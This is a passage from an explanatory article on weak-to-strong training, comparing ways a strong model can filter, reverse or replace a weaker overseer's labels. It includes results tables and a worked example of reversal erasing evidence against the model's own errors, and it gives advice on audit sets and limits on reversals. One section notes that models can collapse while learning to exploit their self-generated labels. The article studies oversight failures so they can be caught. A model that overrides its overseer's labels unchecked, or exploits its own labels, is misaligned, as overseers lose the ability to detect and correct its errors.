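| Trained on true labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the term left the large model less accurate than its supervisor. The term helped on the same dataset when the supervisor was better.

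### Choosing which labels to trust

The selective method in the table lets the large model overrule a label only on questions it can probably answer correctly. Lang and colleagues used questions with known answers to train a classifier that predicts whether the model will answer correctly. If the predicted chance is above 80%, the model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

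The trusted answers came from ARC, a set of science questions, so the target tasks needed no trusted answers of their own. But the classifier didn't transfer to every subject. On GSM8K's school maths problems, it ranked a question the model could answer above one it couldn't 47.7% of the time, slightly less often than the 50% expected from guessing. A trainer who relied on it there would let the model overrule labels more or less at random.

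*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead looks for signs of error in the weak supervisor. Like the probe in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, a small network uses the supervisor's internal activations to estimate whether its answer is right. The large model then trains only on the labels rated most likely to be right. The method drops the rest instead of reversing them, because its tasks have more than two possible answers.

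The table compares large models trained on equal numbers of examples:

| Task, supervisor and large model | Unfiltered weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B and 13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition maths, Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1B and 13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

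In the third row, filtered weak labels beat true ones, mostly because of which puzzles the filter picked. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, accuracy was 43.6%, almost the same as with the supervisor's moves. In the last row, however, most of the gap remained after filtering.

The network needs labelled examples of the same type of task. For chess, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time after training on 100 examples, 84% after 1,000 and 96% after 50,000. A network trained on chess did so only 56% of the time on multiple-choice questions. The knowledge and maths experiments also used true answers to decide how many labels to keep. In a separate chess test, the team set the cut-off with 3,000 labelled puzzles and aimed for at most 10% errors. The filter kept 16% of the remaining puzzles and met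 the target. However, the statistical guarantee behind the cut-off doesn't account for the thousands of cut-offs the team had tried. After correcting for that, no cut-off could guarantee an error rate below about 15%.

This filter doesn't use the large model, so that model's mistakes can't influence which labels the filter keeps. But the overseer must be a model whose activations the trainer can read, so the method can't assess human labels.

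*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) filters labels using only the labels themselves, so it needs no expert labels for the steps. Several AI judges and automatic tests label each step of a biological argument, and the method measures how far they agree on that step and on the 20 most similar ones. Training can then leave out the labels of unreliable groups. However, judges that all make the same mistake will look reliable.

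### Replacing labels

Filters tend to remove hard questions. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured this on maths problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. As they made their filter stricter, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share of problems about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

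The two-stage method recovers some of the questions that the weak model answers inconsistently. In the first stage, the weak model answers each question ten times. The method keeps the most common answer if it appears often enough and otherwise discards the question. The strong model trains on the kept answers. In the second stage, this trained model answers each discarded question ten times, and the method keeps its consistent answers. A fresh copy of the strong model then trains on both sets of answers.

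When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one, accuracy on GSM8K was 75.2% with unfiltered labels, 80.3% after the first stage dropped doubtful labels, and 81.5% after the second stage replaced them. With two DeepSeek models, the figures were 62.4%, 71.1% and 72.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from dropping doubtful labels. Replacing them added only 1.2 points for Llama and 1.8 for DeepSeek, on a test of 1,319 questions.

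The relabelling uses no trusted answers, so nothing stops the strong model from adding a wrong answer that it gives consistently. Setting the filter does require some known answers, because accuracy fell when the filter was too strict and the reported results are the best of several settings.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, let the overseer decide whether each replacement goes ahead. Their method repairs a set of example answers over several rounds:

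1. The trainer splits the examples in half and trains one model on each half.
2. Each model writes new answers for the half it did not see, so it can't simply repeat answers it has memorised.
3. The overseer compares each new answer with the old one.
4. The new answer replaces the old one if the overseer prefers it, up to a limit of 15% of the examples per round. If more qualify, the most confident choices go first.
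5. A fresh model trains on the repaired set.

Ye and colleagues compared this procedure with DPO on maths, database code and safe instruction-following, using small models to provide both the examples and the comparisons. Repairing the examples improved the model in all four of their settings, while DPO improved it little or made it worse. They explain that DPO had to keep the model close to its original version to avoid learning the overseer's errors, and so could not correct the model's original mistakes.

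They repeated the test with people who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. In one case, a participant described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and another participant chose the model's correct explanation instead. Repairing the examples beat DPO again.

Ye and colleagues write that the examples will improve as long as the overseer picks the better answer more than half the time. That is enough only if the new answers are at least as good as the old ones on average. Suppose the new answers would correct 10% of the examples and spoil 15%, and the overseer is right in 55% of comparisons. It would accept corrections to 5.5% of the examples and new errors in 6.75%, so accuracy would fall. The overseer would have to be right 60% of the time to break even. When Ye and colleagues replaced examples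 without any comparisons, performance declined.

The experiments with small models used true example answers to train the overseer. The human version didn't need these answers, but a trainer would still need an audit to know whether the comparisons were good enough.

### How a model can confirm its own mistakes

A model that reverses every label it disagrees with ends up with its own answers as labels, so its agreement with the labels rises to 100% whether its answers are right or wrong. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes this loop in image recognition. The model trains on its most confident predictions, becomes more confident in them and then selects more of the same kind, and nothing outside the loop corrects it. Filtering by confidence reduces this problem, as *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) notes, but it can't remove mistakes that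 the model makes confidently.

Suppose an overseer labels 1,000 questions with two possible answers each and gets 800 right, while the model would get 900 right. Their mistakes could fall on entirely different questions, or the overseer's 200 mistakes could include all 100 of the model's.

| | Different mistakes | Same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which they disagree | 300 | 100 |
| Disagreements in which the model is right | 200 | 100 |
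| Correct labels if the trainer keeps all of them | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Correct labels if the trainer drops the disagreements | 700 of 700 | 800 of 900 |
| Correct labels if the trainer reverses the disagreements | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Model mistakes that the original labels contradict | 100 | 0 |
| Model mistakes that the reversed labels contradict | 0 | 0 |

Reversal produces a net gain of 100 correct labels in both cases. But when the mistakes differ, it also erases the only evidence against the model's 100 errors. In that case, dropping the disagreements would leave 700 labels, all correct, and using a trusted source to settle the 300 disagreements would make all 1,000 correct. When the mistakes are the same, the original labels never contradicted the model's errors, so no way of handling the disagreements can reveal them.

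For reversal to raise accuracy, the model must also be right more often than its overseer. If the model were right only 60% of the time, reversal would cut the number of correct labels from 800 to 600, and agreement would still be 100%.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that weak-to-strong training produces the largest gains when the supervisor and the strong model have learned different things, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Consulting more models therefore doesn't always help. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns about predictions that share a bias.

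Majority-vote rewards can create the same loop. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training on a wrong majority makes that majority larger in the next vote.

### Checking the model's reversals

A trainer should store the original label, the model's prediction and the edited label separately. The trainer can then still measure how often the model agrees with the original labels, although agreement can't show whether the model or the label is correct. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, agreement with the weak labels fell as accuracy rose.

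**The model shouldn't be able to influence the audit set.** The set should be a random sample of all the original judgments, with reference answers from a source that doesn't rely on the model. In the "same mistakes" column, the model is right in every disagreement, so an audit of the disagreements alone would miss the 100 errors the model shares with the overseer. Even a random audit can miss a rare kind of error. If a problem affects 1% of the judgments, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. An audit also can't detect mistakes that the reference answers share with the model.

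A limit on the share of labels the model may reverse bounds the damage. If 80% of the labels are right and the model may reverse 15% of all labels, at least 65% will still be right. But a limit per round, like the one in Ye and colleagues' method, doesn't bound the total, since seven rounds at 15% could reverse every label. The trainer should therefore count changes from the original labels. Each subject also needs its own limit. If questions about medicine make up 10% of the data, the model could reverse every label on them and stay within a 15% limit on the whole dataset. And if the most confident reversals are made first, the limit doesn't stop confident mistakes.

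The trainer trains a second model on the same data, but drops the labels that the first run reversed, and compares both models on the audit set. If reversing the labels does no better than dropping them, the trainer has no reason to accept the risks of reversal. Both runs keep the labels on which the model and the overseer agree, so the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the two share. A small difference may also be due to chance, so the trainer needs to repeat both runs with different random seeds. Luo and colleagues' experiment showed that even a better result doesn't prove the reversals were right.

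Reversals need a new audit as the policy changes, because early success is weak evidence that later reversals will be good. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), training on majority votes can improve a model at first and then make it collapse as it learns to exploit its own labels. Repeated audits can still miss a failure that develops between them. They also become less reliable if the trainer keeps choosing settings that score well on the same sample, so each audit needs some new judgments.

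The trainer can also use trusted labels to correct the training data directly. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong self-generated labels as the main cause of collapse. When only a limited number of true labels were available, using them to correct the errors that most distorted the training updates worked better than other ways of choosing what to correct, which still ended in collapse. But labels chosen this way are not a random sample, and the model has trained on them, so the trainer needs a separate set for the audit.
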